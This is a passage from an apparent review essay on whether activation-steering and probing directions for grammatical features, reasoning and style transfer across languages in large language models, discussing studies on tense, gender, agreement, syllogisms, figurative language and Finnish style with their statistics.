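The researchers generated past, present and future versions of the same sentences and trained probes on the activation at the main verb. The probes transferred best within a language family, and most did poorly on Hindi and Thai. When Thai was left out of training, the probe could still detect the past to some extent but was near chance on the present and future.

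Thai grammar could explain this, but so could the position where the activation was taken. Llama processes text from left to right, so the activation at a verb contains no information from the words after it, and *láew* normally comes after the verb. Grammar is also a weaker explanation for Hindi, which does mark tense on its verbs. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suggest that differences in script and language family contribute too.

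To find where the model uses tense, Tumurchuluun and colleagues gave it a complete sentence followed by an unfinished one, such as "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she". They added noise to the words that carry tense, which made the model less likely to continue with "ate". They then restored the original activations at different layers, and restoring the output of the attention step around layer 16 helped most. Because they restored each language's own activations, this experiment shows only that the model processes tense at a similar depth in each language. The model could still use a different direction for each one, so the experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that tense occupies a small subspace that languages share.

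The steering experiment tests more directly whether the languages share features, because it used English features in German. The model answered multiple-choice questions such as "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", with the options "barks", "barked" and "will bark". The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the researchers made the English features at layer 15 five times as strong.

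| Features strengthened | English past | English present | English future | German past | German present | German future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 39 | 76 | 63 | 60 | 44 |
| Past | 84 | 36 | 85 | 68 | 65 | 42 |
| Present | 77 | 42 | 81 | 61 | 66 | 42 |
| Future | 83 | 38 | 87 | 66 | 64 | 44 |

The English past features improved German past-tense answers by five points, but they also improved English future-tense answers by nine points, so the German gain may not be evidence of a shared past-tense direction. Features that favour the past tense should have made future-tense answers worse, by making "barked" more likely after "tomorrow". All four past features at this layer are also on the list of future features, which partly explains why the two sets have similar effects. The researchers kept whatever features improved accuracy on 30 practice questions per tense, so some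 may help with tense in general or with this type of question.

The present features give clearer evidence of transfer. When the researchers strengthened them at layers 15 and 16 together, correct German answers rose from 60% to 72% for the present and fell from 63% to 53% for the past, which is what a push towards the present should do. Strengthening the English future features never improved German future answers. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suspect this is because German often puts the main verb at the end, but they don't rule out tokenisation or word frequency. They didn't test steering in Thai.

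### Steering a whole sentence

Steering can go wrong at every token a model generates, so it has more chances to fail in a sentence than in a multiple-choice answer, which takes one token. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in English, whose tenses and aspects combine unusually regularly. They computed directions for three tenses and four aspects in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, the direction from past to future was almost perpendicular to the direction from perfect ("has driven") to progressive ("is driving"), so the model represents tense and aspect largely separately.

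When the models could write any sentence, steering produced the intended tense 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen. For aspect, the rates were 66% in Llama and 51% in Qwen. Success rates were lower when the prompt called for a particular sentence, for example by asking the model to repeat a given sentence exactly. On these tasks, they ranged from 18%, for aspect in both models, to 73%, for tense in Qwen.

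These figures count a sentence as a success even if steering changed its topic. When asked for one sentence without steering, Llama wrote about a policy of background checks for new employees. With steering towards the past, it wrote about the sun shining at a wedding, and with steering towards the present, it introduced itself as a 25-year-old student. In the repetition task, steering towards the past turned "He has thought about this" into "He had not thought about anything else", which has the right tense but a different meaning. Steering may change the meaning because past-tense and present-tense sentences tend to be about different things, and the directions include some of that difference.

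The timing of steering also matters. In a few examples that Klerings and colleagues examined closely, steering worked best just before the verb, where it changed "It is snowing" to "It was snowing". Steering that started at the verb came too late to have any effect, and steering throughout the sentence produced "It was a day".

The best point in a sentence to start steering probably depends on the language. A Japanese verb usually comes at the end of the sentence, with the tense ending after the stem. In Mandarin, a time word normally comes before the verb and the particle *le* after it. Steering that starts just before the verb would be too late there to add "yesterday" in its usual place, even if the vector represented past time.

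### Gender in Spanish and French

Spanish and French have two kinds of gender. In Spanish, *actriz* ("actress") is feminine because it refers to a woman, but *mesa* ("table") is feminine only by convention. English has the first kind, in "he" and "she", but not the second. Brinkmann and colleagues' sample sentences for gender are all about named people, as in "When Sarah was at the park, she", so they don't test the second kind.

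Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate grammatical gender from associations with men and women, so that researchers could measure gender bias without counting grammar as bias. For each language, they put about 6,000 nouns for inanimate things into neutral sentences and computed the difference between the mean embeddings of masculine and feminine nouns. They then ablated this direction and measured the gap that remained between masculine and feminine words along a separate direction for associations with men and women. On average, the gap for inanimate nouns shrank by 93%, while pairs such as *actor* and *actriz* kept 82% of theirs. The two kinds of gender therefore seem to be largely separable.

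An English gender vector might make a Spanish sentence describe a woman instead of a man without affecting *mesa*. That would be the correct result, but a test that counted all feminine words could underestimate the vector's effect.

Xiao and Li computed separate directions for Spanish and French and didn't test either direction on the other language. They also used encoders, which represent text but don't generate it, so they couldn't test steering. Spanish and French both divide nouns into masculine and feminine, and the results may not hold for languages with three genders or a different division. Xiao and Li cite earlier work in which gender information transferred better between languages with similar gender categories, whether or not the languages were closely related.

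### Do the middle layers work in English?

Research on whether models "think in English" is relevant to the objection that a model may keep meaning separate from form, because it examines what the middle layers contain before the model produces a word.

Researchers often use the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce from there. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applies it to four open models writing French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* appeared in the output. Grammatical words such as *du* didn't appear in English first. In Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared in earlier layers ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B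 to 71% in Gemma 2 27B.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. English vectors generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. English vectors can therefore work across very different languages, at least for concepts expressed with ordinary nouns and verbs. This may not hold for grammatical markers, because logit lens results suggest that a model may produce them without passing through English.

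However, the logit lens may overstate the role of English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared it with a method that finds the language whose typical activations are most similar to a given activation. On the same activations, the logit lens favoured English more, while the other method gave more weight to the languages used in the task. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes an alternative to the idea that models translate into English before reasoning. The middle layers may contain shared concepts organised somewhat like English because English dominates the training data. The steering results are compatible with either account.

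Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, altered the activations instead of only reading them. They chose passages that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another. They then copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. If this improved the translation only when both prompts used the same passage, the activation must have contained information about the passage's content.

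In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying an activation from a prompt that asked for translation into English switched the output to English from about layer 16 onward, even if the activation came from a different passage. The content transferred from layer 17 onward. On reading-comprehension questions, copying from a successful version of the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from a different question never did better than guessing. The model settled on a particular non-English language only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found that these changes occur in the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

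This supports the objection, because the content is available several layers before the model settles on the language. But the experiment doesn't show whether the content includes tense, or only things like who did what. If the shared concepts lean towards English, they probably represent English distinctions better than others. An English past-tense vector might then work fairly well in Mandarin, while a vector for the difference between Turkish *-DI* and *-mIş* might be weak in every other language.

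### An English past-tense vector in Mandarin

Mandarin is a good test of these ideas because its verbs have no past-tense ending for an English past-tense vector to produce. The vector could make the model add a time word or an aspect particle, or it could leave the sentence unchanged. Nobody appears to have published this test. Brinkmann and colleagues included Chinese in their comparison of features but not in their steering experiments, and Schut and colleagues steered Mandarin only towards topics. Klerings and colleagues left tenseless languages to future work, including whether models represent the past the same way in "he was" and "yesterday".

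The closest existing evidence comes from classifiers. Li and Wisniewski (2021), in *Are Neural Networks Extracting Linguistic Properties or Memorizing Training Data?*, labelled 174,347 pairs of Chinese sentences and French translations with the tense of the French verb. They trained multilingual BERT, an older language model, to predict the label from either the Chinese or the French sentence alone. Its average precision over the three tenses was 95% for French and 68% for Chinese. Li and Wisniewski conclude that BERT had learned surface patterns instead of an abstract notion of time. Another likely reason for the lower precision in Chinese is that some of the Chinese sentences don't specify the time. Of the Chinese sentences with a past-tense translation, 75% had no explicit time marker.

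If the model added a time word such as *zuótiān* ("yesterday"), this would be the best evidence that the vector represents past time and not just English verb forms. But the English examples used to build the vector would have to contain no time words, or the vector might only represent "yesterday". Tumurchuluun and colleagues have a suitable version of their dataset without time words. A future-tense vector should also make the model add words like *míngtiān* ("tomorrow"), and random vectors should not make it add either kind of word. The results of Schut and colleagues make it plausible that the model would add *zuótiān*, since English vectors seem able to promote words of that kind.

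If the model added the Mandarin aspect particle *le*, the result would be ambiguous. *Le* marks completion but implies past time by default, so the vector could represent completion, past time or both. *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) notes that *le* also has unrelated uses, as in *tài hǎo le* ("great!").

Sentences about states would help to separate tense from completion. English uses the past tense in "he was tall", but *tā gāo le* means "he has got taller", so a vector that added *le* here as a substitute for the English past tense would get the meaning wrong. Another test is to compare the separate English directions for tense and aspect. If *le* appears because of completion, a vector for the English perfect should produce it more often than a vector for the past tense.

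If steering didn't change the model's sentence, the English vector might have failed, or it might have conveyed past time without leaving a visible sign. To find out, one could steer the model only while it reads the ambiguous *wǒ qù tā jiā*, then turn steering off and have it translate the sentence into English, where it must choose between "go" and "went". If the model chose "went" more often than it did with random vectors, the English vector would have conveyed past time even though the Mandarin sentence hadn't changed.

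If the English vector didn't change the translation, the researcher could repeat the test with a vector built from Mandarin sentences containing *zuótiān* ("yesterday") and *míngtiān* ("tomorrow"). If the Mandarin vector changed the translation, the English vector would have failed to transfer. If neither vector changed it, the method might be too weak to detect an effect.

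## Whether steering weakens as languages grow less alike

If steering weakened steadily as languages grew less alike overall, researchers could use a typological database to predict where an English vector is likely to fail, such as whether a past-tense vector would work poorly in Mandarin, without testing it directly. Two studies from 2026 looked for this pattern in grammatical agreement. Boguraev and colleagues found that interventions transfer less well between less similar languages, while Rahbar found no reliable trend. Both used cosine distance over URIEL's syntactic features, so the distance measure is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

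### A decline at nine positions

Boguraev and colleagues worked with fifteen languages and four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search to learn directions for three constructions. Swapping two sentences' positions along a direction should make the model continue one sentence as if it were the other. For number agreement, the swap should change "is" to "are". For gender agreement, it should change "he" to "she" after "James lied because". The third construction is the embedded question. After "I know that she saw", the verb still needs an object, but "I know what she saw" can end there because "what" is already the object.

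For each language and construction, they learned directions at three positions in the sentence and applied them to the other languages. The score rises as the swap makes the new word more likely and the original word less likely. They kept the best score from any layer and used a regression to estimate how the score changes with distance between languages. The table shows the estimated change for each standard deviation increase in distance.

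| Construction | Languages | Early position | Middle position | Late position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 12 | −0.58 | −0.56 | −0.43 |
| Gender agreement | 13 | −0.46 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| Embedded question | 7 (5 at the late position) | −0.54 | −0.78 | −1.04 |

All nine estimates are negative (p < 0.001). Boguraev and colleagues had expected small models to share more mechanisms between languages because they have less room for separate ones, but model size had no significant effect of its own. At three of the nine positions, distance mattered slightly more in larger models.

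Directions often transferred better within a language family, but family alone doesn't explain the pattern. For number and gender agreement, the advantage was significant only for some models and positions, and for embedded questions it was never significant.

Boguraev and colleagues also studied which languages transfer well in mGPT, the only one of their models with public training data. Languages that were good sources of directions tended to be good targets too, and the researchers call these hubs. Hubs tend to resemble many of the other languages in the sample. A language's hub score correlated with its typical similarity to the others at 0.59 for number agreement, 0.85 for gender agreement and 0.75 for embedded questions. Its correlations with the amount of training text were 0.23, 0.72 and 0.20. Similarity was the better predictor for number agreement and embedded questions, but the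 amount of text was nearly as good for gender agreement. Each correlation covers only 7 to 13 languages, so the differences between them could easily be chance.

### Probes that fail in distant languages

Rahbar applied each of the seventeen agreement probes to the other sixteen languages. Accuracy fell as the distance between the languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66. On its own, this looks like good evidence that a model represents agreement differently in less similar languages.

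However, the probes for the more unusual languages also did badly on their own language. The correlation between a probe's accuracy on its own language and that language's average distance from the others was −0.74. The Arabic probe was at chance, like the Turkish one, while the Urdu probe scored 43.3% and the Hindi probe 37.5%. Because the Hindi probe can't detect agreement errors in Hindi, it can't show whether Hindi and Spanish share a representation of agreement.

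The amount of data used to train the probes doesn't explain these failures. Sixteen of the probes were trained on 180 sentence pairs each. The Basque probe was trained on only 163 but reached 75.5%, even though Basque is the second most distant language in the sample. The Hindi score is too far below chance to be bad luck, and Rahbar suspects a fault such as reversed labels or a reading taken at the wrong word. Leaving out only Hindi barely changes the correlations.

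Leaving out all four languages weakens the correlation between distance and transfer from −0.66 to −0.47, and the share of the variation that distance accounts for falls from 43% to 22%. The failed probes may have exaggerated the trend, but the four languages are also among the five most distant, and removing the extremes of a range usually weakens a correlation even when every measurement is good. Rahbar looked for an equally distant set of languages with working probes to remove instead, but the sample had none, so these data can't show how much of the trend comes from failed probes.

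Steering avoids part of this problem, since directions from the failed probes still had an effect. In Rahbar's steering experiment, a direction taken from another language beat random directions in 223 of 272 language pairs. The raw size of the effect was unrelated to the distance between the languages (r = +0.08). Random directions tended to have larger effects in more distant pairs (r = +0.24), perhaps because any disturbance affects the model more when it processes an unusual language. After Rahbar subtracted the effect of random directions on each target language, the steering effect declined weakly with distance (r = −0.22).

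### Counting languages instead of pairs

The p-value for this decline is 0.0006 if the 272 pairs count as independent observations and 0.155 if the seventeen languages do. A small example shows how the same data can produce such different p-values.

Suppose languages A, B and C resemble one another and language D resembles none of them. A researcher steers a model in each language with directions from the other three, which gives twelve results.

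| Languages | Distance | Steering effect in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, A and C, B and C | 0.1 | 4 |
| A and D, B and D, C and D | 0.5 | 1 |

The correlation between distance and effect is −1, the strongest possible. To find how often chance would produce this, the researcher could shuffle the twelve effects among the twelve pairs. The six low effects can land on 924 different sets of six pairs, and only one of those sets contains all six distant pairs. The p-value is therefore 1/924, or about 0.001.

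But all six low effects involve D. The model may have seen little text in D, or D may be hard to steer for some other reason unrelated to grammar. If so, the six low effects reflect one unusual language and are not independent evidence that steering weakens as languages grow less alike.

Permuting the language labels avoids this mistake. The researcher keeps the table of effects intact and shuffles only the language names. The language with the low effects is then equally likely to be named A, B, C or D, so it matches D's distances in one case out of four. This gives a p-value of 0.25, which is reasonable for a pattern that depends on one language out of four. Nathan Mantel described this kind of test in 1967 for studying disease clusters.

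Each language in Rahbar's data appears in 32 of the 272 pairs, so one unusual language can affect many results. When Rahbar shuffled the language labels, about one shuffle in six produced a steering trend at least as strong as the real one. For probes, none of 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as strong as the real one, −0.66. But the test assumes that the languages are interchangeable, which isn't quite true of a sample that includes five Romance languages as well as Hindi and Urdu, which are closely related.

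Seventeen languages may be too few to detect a weak effect of distance, so a p-value of 0.155 doesn't rule one out. Even if the decline is real, a correlation of −0.22 would account for only about 5% of the variation between pairs, so distance would be a poor guide to whether a vector works in a particular language.

### Why the two studies disagree

Boguraev and colleagues account for some of the dependence between pairs by including a random intercept, an adjustment to the average score, for each source language, target language and model. If directions from every language work badly in Farsi, the Farsi intercept can account for the low scores, so they aren't mistaken for an effect of distance. These adjustments deal with much of the problem in the four-language example, but they don't let the effect of distance vary between languages. The researchers included terms for this at first, but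 removed them so that the regression would converge. Without such terms, a regression can make an effect look more certain than it is. Permuting the language labels in their data would show whether the decline passes the test that Rahbar's steering trend failed.

The results may also depend on which language pairs are included. Rahbar's 272 pairs exclude a language paired with itself, and Boguraev and colleagues don't state whether their regression does. A language has zero distance from itself, and its own directions usually work best, so including these pairs would make the decline steeper. With seven languages, they would be one pair in seven. The embedded question, the construction with seven languages, has the two largest estimates in the table, even though related languages have no significant advantage there. One would expect this pattern if these same-language pairs were contributing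 to the result.

Boguraev and colleagues trained their directions to change the model's output, while Rahbar took directions from classifiers, and such directions often steer poorly. If a direction contains much that is irrelevant to agreement, its effects will vary for reasons unrelated to distance, which could hide a real decline. Rahbar also steered at only one layer, in the middle of the model. Including the four failed probes doesn't seem to hide a trend, since the correlation between distance and the corrected steering effect is only −0.09 without them.

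The choice of test sentences could have a similar effect. Boguraev and colleagues used simple templates that match closely across languages, so a direction learned from "the man near the cabinet" is applied to nearly the same sentence in Italian. Rahbar used MultiBLiMP, whose sentences come from natural text and differ between languages in topic and vocabulary as well as grammar. These differences make Rahbar's results noisier but probably closer to ordinary use.

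Subtracting the effect of random directions moved Rahbar's estimate from slightly positive to negative, closer to the result of Boguraev and colleagues, so the subtraction can't explain the disagreement.

Rahbar's choice of model is another possible reason. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared 21 models, including several from the XGLM family that Rahbar used. At the layers where sharing between languages peaked, it measured how many dimensions are needed to capture 98% of the variation in a model's activations. The 4.5-billion-parameter XGLM needed 1,702, while Qwen3-8B and the largest BLOOM model tested each needed two, because a few dimensions with very large values account for nearly all the variation in those two models.

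This also affected their measures of sharing. XGLM scored level with OPT, a mostly English model, on a measure that depends on the dominant dimensions, but slightly ahead of BLOOM on one that checks whether a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages. If XGLM spreads what languages share over many dimensions, a single steering direction may capture less of it. But Holmström and colleagues didn't study agreement or any of the four models that Boguraev and colleagues used, and the overall spread of activations reveals little about where a model represents one concept.

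The samples of languages also differ. The twelve languages in the number-agreement test by Boguraev and colleagues are all Indo-European, and half are Romance. Rahbar's seventeen include Finnish, Estonian, Turkish, Basque and Arabic. The gender-agreement test does include Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but these three distant languages could produce most of the trend, as language D does in the example.

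A modest decline in steering as languages grow less alike seems more likely than none. Boguraev and colleagues found one in three constructions with data from four models, and Rahbar's corrected estimate also suggests one. It is unclear how steep the decline is, and neither study shows that grammar causes it.

### Shared vocabulary and training data

Languages with similar grammar often also share words, parts of words and a script. A model's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, may use the same token for *animal* in English and Spanish, and the model then starts from the same list of numbers in both languages. A direction learned in English could work in Spanish partly because of these shared tokens, even if the grammar were different.

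Boguraev and colleagues compared typological distance with measures of shared tokens, related words and shared Grambank features. Languages that were similar on one measure tended to be similar on the others, and there were too few languages to estimate the effect of each separately. Shared tokens can't fully explain the transfer, because directions also transferred better than the controls between languages with different scripts.

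Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of shared tokens by controlling them directly in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*. They studied learning instead of steering, using small GPT-2 models that they trained from scratch. In most English sentences, the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so it is unclear which of the two the verb agrees with. In "The dogs near the donkey play", the two differ, and the verb agrees with the subject, "dogs". The researchers trained models on a first language with or without sentences of this kind, froze the models' layers, and continued training on English text with all such sentences removed. They then tested how often each model preferred the correct English verb.

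The table shows how many percentage points the informative sentences in the first language added to accuracy in English. For the last two columns, the researchers gave English new token numbers, so that it shared only 1,000 tokens, or none, with the first language.

| First language | Normal overlap | 1,000 shared tokens | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.45 | 5.76 | 0.79 |
| German | 1.68 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
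| Russian | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.53 | 0.13 | −0.26 |

A difference in vocabulary can look like a difference in grammar. With normal token overlap, the benefit shrinks from English to German to Russian to Japanese, as it would if grammatical distance reduced it. But in the English row, where the grammar is identical throughout, most of the benefit also disappears when the two versions of English share no tokens. Sharing just 1,000 tokens was enough to restore the full benefit for English.

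These effects are small, and even the best model chose the correct verb only about 61% of the time. On a second test, made from natural sentences, English was the only first language that reliably helped. Yamaguchi and colleagues also froze most of the model before training it on the second language, whereas large multilingual models learn many languages at once and may connect them differently.

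Earlier research on larger models is mixed. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) describes shared tokens as possible anchors between languages, but says they can also cause interference. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that overlap can help or hurt depending on the task.

Differences in training data also make languages hard to compare. In their study of how training on one language helps with another, Harmsen and colleagues found that English was the best source on average. When they adjusted for script, family relationship, geography and the amount of Wikipedia text in each language, Marathi and Filipino came out on top instead. The top languages varied with the details of the adjustment, but English lost first place regardless. Raw results can therefore make an effect of a language's resources look like an effect of its structure. Too little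 training text might also explain why Rahbar's probes failed, but Rahbar couldn't separate it from two other possible causes, awkward division of long words into tokens and real differences in grammar.

These influences are hard to remove statistically after an experiment. The partial Mantel test, a version of the permutation test, holds a second factor constant, but Harmsen and colleagues avoided it because it produces too many false positives. Changing one factor at a time, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did with tokens, gives clearer answers.

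An earlier report that steering transfers less well over greater distances has the same difficulty. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) learned vectors that push another language's activations towards those for English, to improve answers to questions in that language. When they applied one language's vector to another, transfer declined as the distance between the two languages' activations grew. That distance doesn't measure how much their grammars differ, and the researchers say that training data strongly affects how close a language's activations are to English. They tested only six pairs, such as Spanish to German and Japanese to Chinese, and their vectors represent a shift between languages rather than a concept like number or tense.

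Mahmoud and colleagues also report that the vectors hurt performance on English prompts more when they come from more distant languages. Their figures for Llama 2 don't fit this well. The model solved 32.0% of English maths problems without steering, 26.4% with the French vector and 30.8% with the Bengali one.

Distance between languages may also matter for some methods and not others. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) tested prompts whose examples were in a different language from the task. The similarity of the two languages, as measured by URIEL, did not correlate strongly with success for most combinations of model and task. Even if distance predicts the results of fine-tuning, for example, it may not predict the results of steering.

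### Languages without the category

Rahbar's seventeen languages all mark agreement on the verb. Boguraev and colleagues left Chinese, Japanese and Korean out of their number-agreement test, and all thirteen languages in their gender test have separate written words for "he" and "she". Both studies therefore compare languages that share the grammatical category being tested. They can show whether a direction for number works less well in Farsi than in Italian, but not what happens to a direction when the target language lacks the category, as Mandarin lacks past tense.

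The closest evidence comes from *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026), which covers 29 languages in six models. Verbs change with the subject in 24 of the languages. They don't in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, and in English they change only in forms like "speaks". The researchers gave each model a prompt such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: I". They then replaced the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, with its output from the same prompt ending in "he". If this made "speaks" more likely, the head helps to produce agreement. They repeated this for every head to map the important heads for each language, then measured how similar the maps were.

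In every model family, the maps were much more similar between two languages with agreement than between one with it and one without it. In all six models, the English maps were more similar to those of languages with agreement when the English verb needed its *-s* than when it didn't. This English result is the most useful because it compares two kinds of sentence in the same language, so vocabulary, training data and typological distance can't easily explain it.

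The maps for languages without agreement may differ from the others simply because they are mostly noise. If the verb has the same form after "I" and "he", copying a head's output has little to restore, and a noisy map won't closely resemble any other map. The maps for the four languages without agreement weren't very similar to one another either. The results therefore show that models share machinery for agreement where a language requires it, but not that they handle the other languages differently.

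Gidi and colleagues could use the same data to test whether marking or overall distance matters more. Swedish, Danish and Norwegian are closely related to German but have no agreement, while Turkish is unrelated but has it. The German map should be more similar to the Turkish one if marking matters more, and to the Swedish one if overall distance does. They grouped the languages by marking and didn't report this comparison.

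Agreement can't fully test steering, however, because it adds almost no meaning. A Swedish verb has the same present-tense form for every subject, so a vector for verb agreement has nothing to change there. A better test would use a concept that speakers can still express when their grammar doesn't mark it.

Definiteness, the difference between "a dog" and "the dog", would be a good feature to test. Hungarian has articles, as English does, but the two languages are unrelated, and Hungarian puts words like "in" and "under" after the noun or attaches them as endings. Russian is related to English, uses prepositions and has a similar basic word order, but has no articles. Trying an English definiteness vector in both languages would separate the effect of grammatical marking from that of overall similarity to English, as comparing Japanese and Mandarin would for tense. To measure the vector's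 effect in Russian, a researcher could look for words like *etot* ("this") and for changes in word order, or ask judges whether the text treats the dog as already known to the reader.

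## Steering politeness, certainty, values and reasoning in other languages

Reasoning and tone, like refusal, have no grammatical marker of their own, so if an English vector for either one fails in Telugu, Telugu grammar is unlikely to be the reason. Some grammars do require speakers to mark politeness, certainty or gender, so these concepts might transfer less well than abstract behaviours such as reasoning. Researchers have tested several abstract behaviours across languages, but very few have tried to steer the concepts that only some grammars mark.

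### Judging arguments in ten languages

"All birds can fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. Language models, like people, often label such arguments invalid because the conclusion is implausible, and label invalid arguments valid when the conclusion is plausible. Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, tried to correct this bias by steering. They built English syllogisms from 24 logical schemes and had GPT-4 translate them into nine other languages.

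For each model, they averaged the activations for English syllogisms that the model had correctly judged valid, and did the same for invalid ones. They also trained a probe on English to predict validity. Given a new syllogism in any language, the probe chose one of the two averages, C, and steering moved the activation x towards it:

x′ = x + α(C − x)

They set α to 1, which cancels x and leaves x′ = C. The steered activation then contains no information about the particular syllogism, so the model's answer depends mostly on the probe's prediction. The table shows how many percentage points this added to each model's accuracy.

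| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | EuroLLM 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.2 | 16.9 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 12.1 |
| Spanish | 26.3 | 19.9 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 1.8 |
| French | 23.1 | 21.3 | 22.3 | 30.3 | −2.0 |
| German | 25.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 | 28.5 | 5.2 |
| Italian | 24.4 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 22.9 | −5.9 |
| Russian | 21.4 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 22.9 | 3.2 |
| Chinese | 22.4 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 26.8 | 13.4 |
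| Bengali | 14.1 | 6.2 | −4.2 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Telugu | 1.8 | 8.5 | −9.0 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Swahili | 4.9 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 |

In the first four models, Spanish or German gained most among the nine other languages, and Telugu or Swahili gained least. Bengali, Telugu and Swahili probably did badly because the models had seen little text in them, or because GPT-4's translations were worse. Similarity to English doesn't explain the ranking well. Russian and Bengali are related to English and Chinese isn't, yet Chinese gained about as much as Russian and far more than Bengali. Swahili gained little, although it uses the Latin alphabet and puts the verb before the object, as English does.

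The languages rank differently in EuroLLM, a model built for European languages. Chinese gained the most, while Italian lost 5.9 points in EuroLLM but gained 22.9 in Llama. Italian grammar can't explain that difference, because it is the same for both models.

Most of the loss in other languages came from the English probe, which was worse at recognising valid arguments in those languages. In the first four models, its accuracy was between 92% and 97% in English but averaged between 81% and 92% in the other languages. When the probe was right, models steered with the English averages answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time in the other languages. Maraia and colleagues didn't train probes on the other languages, so it is unclear whether a Telugu probe, for example, would have done better.

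Some of the loss occurs even within English. When the researchers reworded the English syllogisms, for instance by replacing "all" with "every single", Qwen's steered accuracy fell from 97.3% to 88.7%. Its average in the nine other languages was 83.4%. Changes in wording like these could therefore account for more than half of the gap between English and the other languages.

The researchers also trained small networks to turn the activation for a concrete syllogism into the one for its abstract form, such as "all X are Y". In Mistral, counting only cases where the probe was right, one such network gave 91.7% accuracy in English and 48.1% in the other languages. A simpler linear mapping gave 81.8% in English and 76.4% in the others. The more flexible network apparently learned details specific to English, so an intervention that works best in English may not be best for other languages.

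### Metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm

Liu and colleagues had four models continue plain image captions in six languages. Steering with directions from other languages raised the average share of continuations with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%, even though figurative language depends more on particular words than logic does and so should be harder to transfer. German gained most in all four models. Bengali gained least in three of them, and English in the fourth, Ministral.

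The average gain was 17.2 points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm. The result for idioms is the most surprising, because idioms rarely work when translated word for word. Apparently, a vector can transfer a tendency to use idioms without transferring the idioms themselves. With a Spanish idiom vector, for example, Llama wrote in English that a boy "grinned from ear to ear". Sarcasm was hard to produce even with a language's own vector, so its low figure isn't good evidence that it fails to transfer.

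In Qwen3-8B, Bengali worked much better as a source of steering directions than as a target. Bengali directions raised the rate of figures of speech in other languages by 18.9 points on average, while directions from other languages lowered the Bengali rate by 0.6 points. The model seems to represent Bengali figures of speech well enough to yield useful directions but is poor at writing them. When prompted directly in Bengali for a figure of speech, Qwen3-8B produced one 20.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for Ministral, where steering in Bengali worked better.

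Liu and colleagues tested whether the directions had something in common by averaging those from all languages except the target. This average worked at least as well as the target language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. Removing the shared part from the target language's own direction made it steer less well in all 24.

The shared part may not be specific to one figure of speech, because averaging the directions for the other figures of speech also raised the rate. The original vectors come from comparing figurative sentences with image captions, so they may partly represent livelier writing. Livelier writing can't explain the whole effect, because some of it remained when the researchers replaced the captions with literal sentences from the same sources as the figurative ones.

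### Cheerful and conversational Finnish

Leino and Karlgren (2025), in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, tested English style vectors in Finnish, the only other language they studied. They used Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on both languages. They had another model rewrite 157 informal passages from English podcasts, once in a formal style and once in an exaggeratedly jolly one. They used these texts to compute one vector for conversational style and one for jolliness. They then steered Poro's answers to 100 questions and had a judge model compare each answer with the unsteered one.

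The jolly answer fitted its style better in 98% of English comparisons and 96% of Finnish ones. For conversational style, it was 92% and 83%. Jolliness may transfer better because much of it consists of emojis and exclamation marks, which are the same in both languages, whereas conversational Finnish has its own words and grammar.

One of the Finnish answers contains *ihmiset aina laittaa* ("people always put"), with a singular verb after a plural subject. Written Finnish requires the plural *laittavat*, but the singular is normal in speech. Leino and Karlgren give this answer as an example of steering that damaged the grammar, and other parts of it would be wrong even in casual speech. But this feature of spoken Finnish couldn't have come from the English podcasts. Unless it is an accident, steering towards words like "gonna" and "yeah" produced colloquial Finnish grammar, which we would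 not expect from the argument from grammar. Counting such forms across all the answers, with and without steering, would be much better evidence than one sentence.

The win rates count a slight change of style the same as a large one, so steering could have had a much weaker effect in Finnish than in English and the win rates would not show it. The study also lacked comparisons with random vectors or vectors built from Finnish. Poro was trained on a lot of Finnish text, and the vectors might work less well in a model trained on less.

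### Human values in sixteen languages

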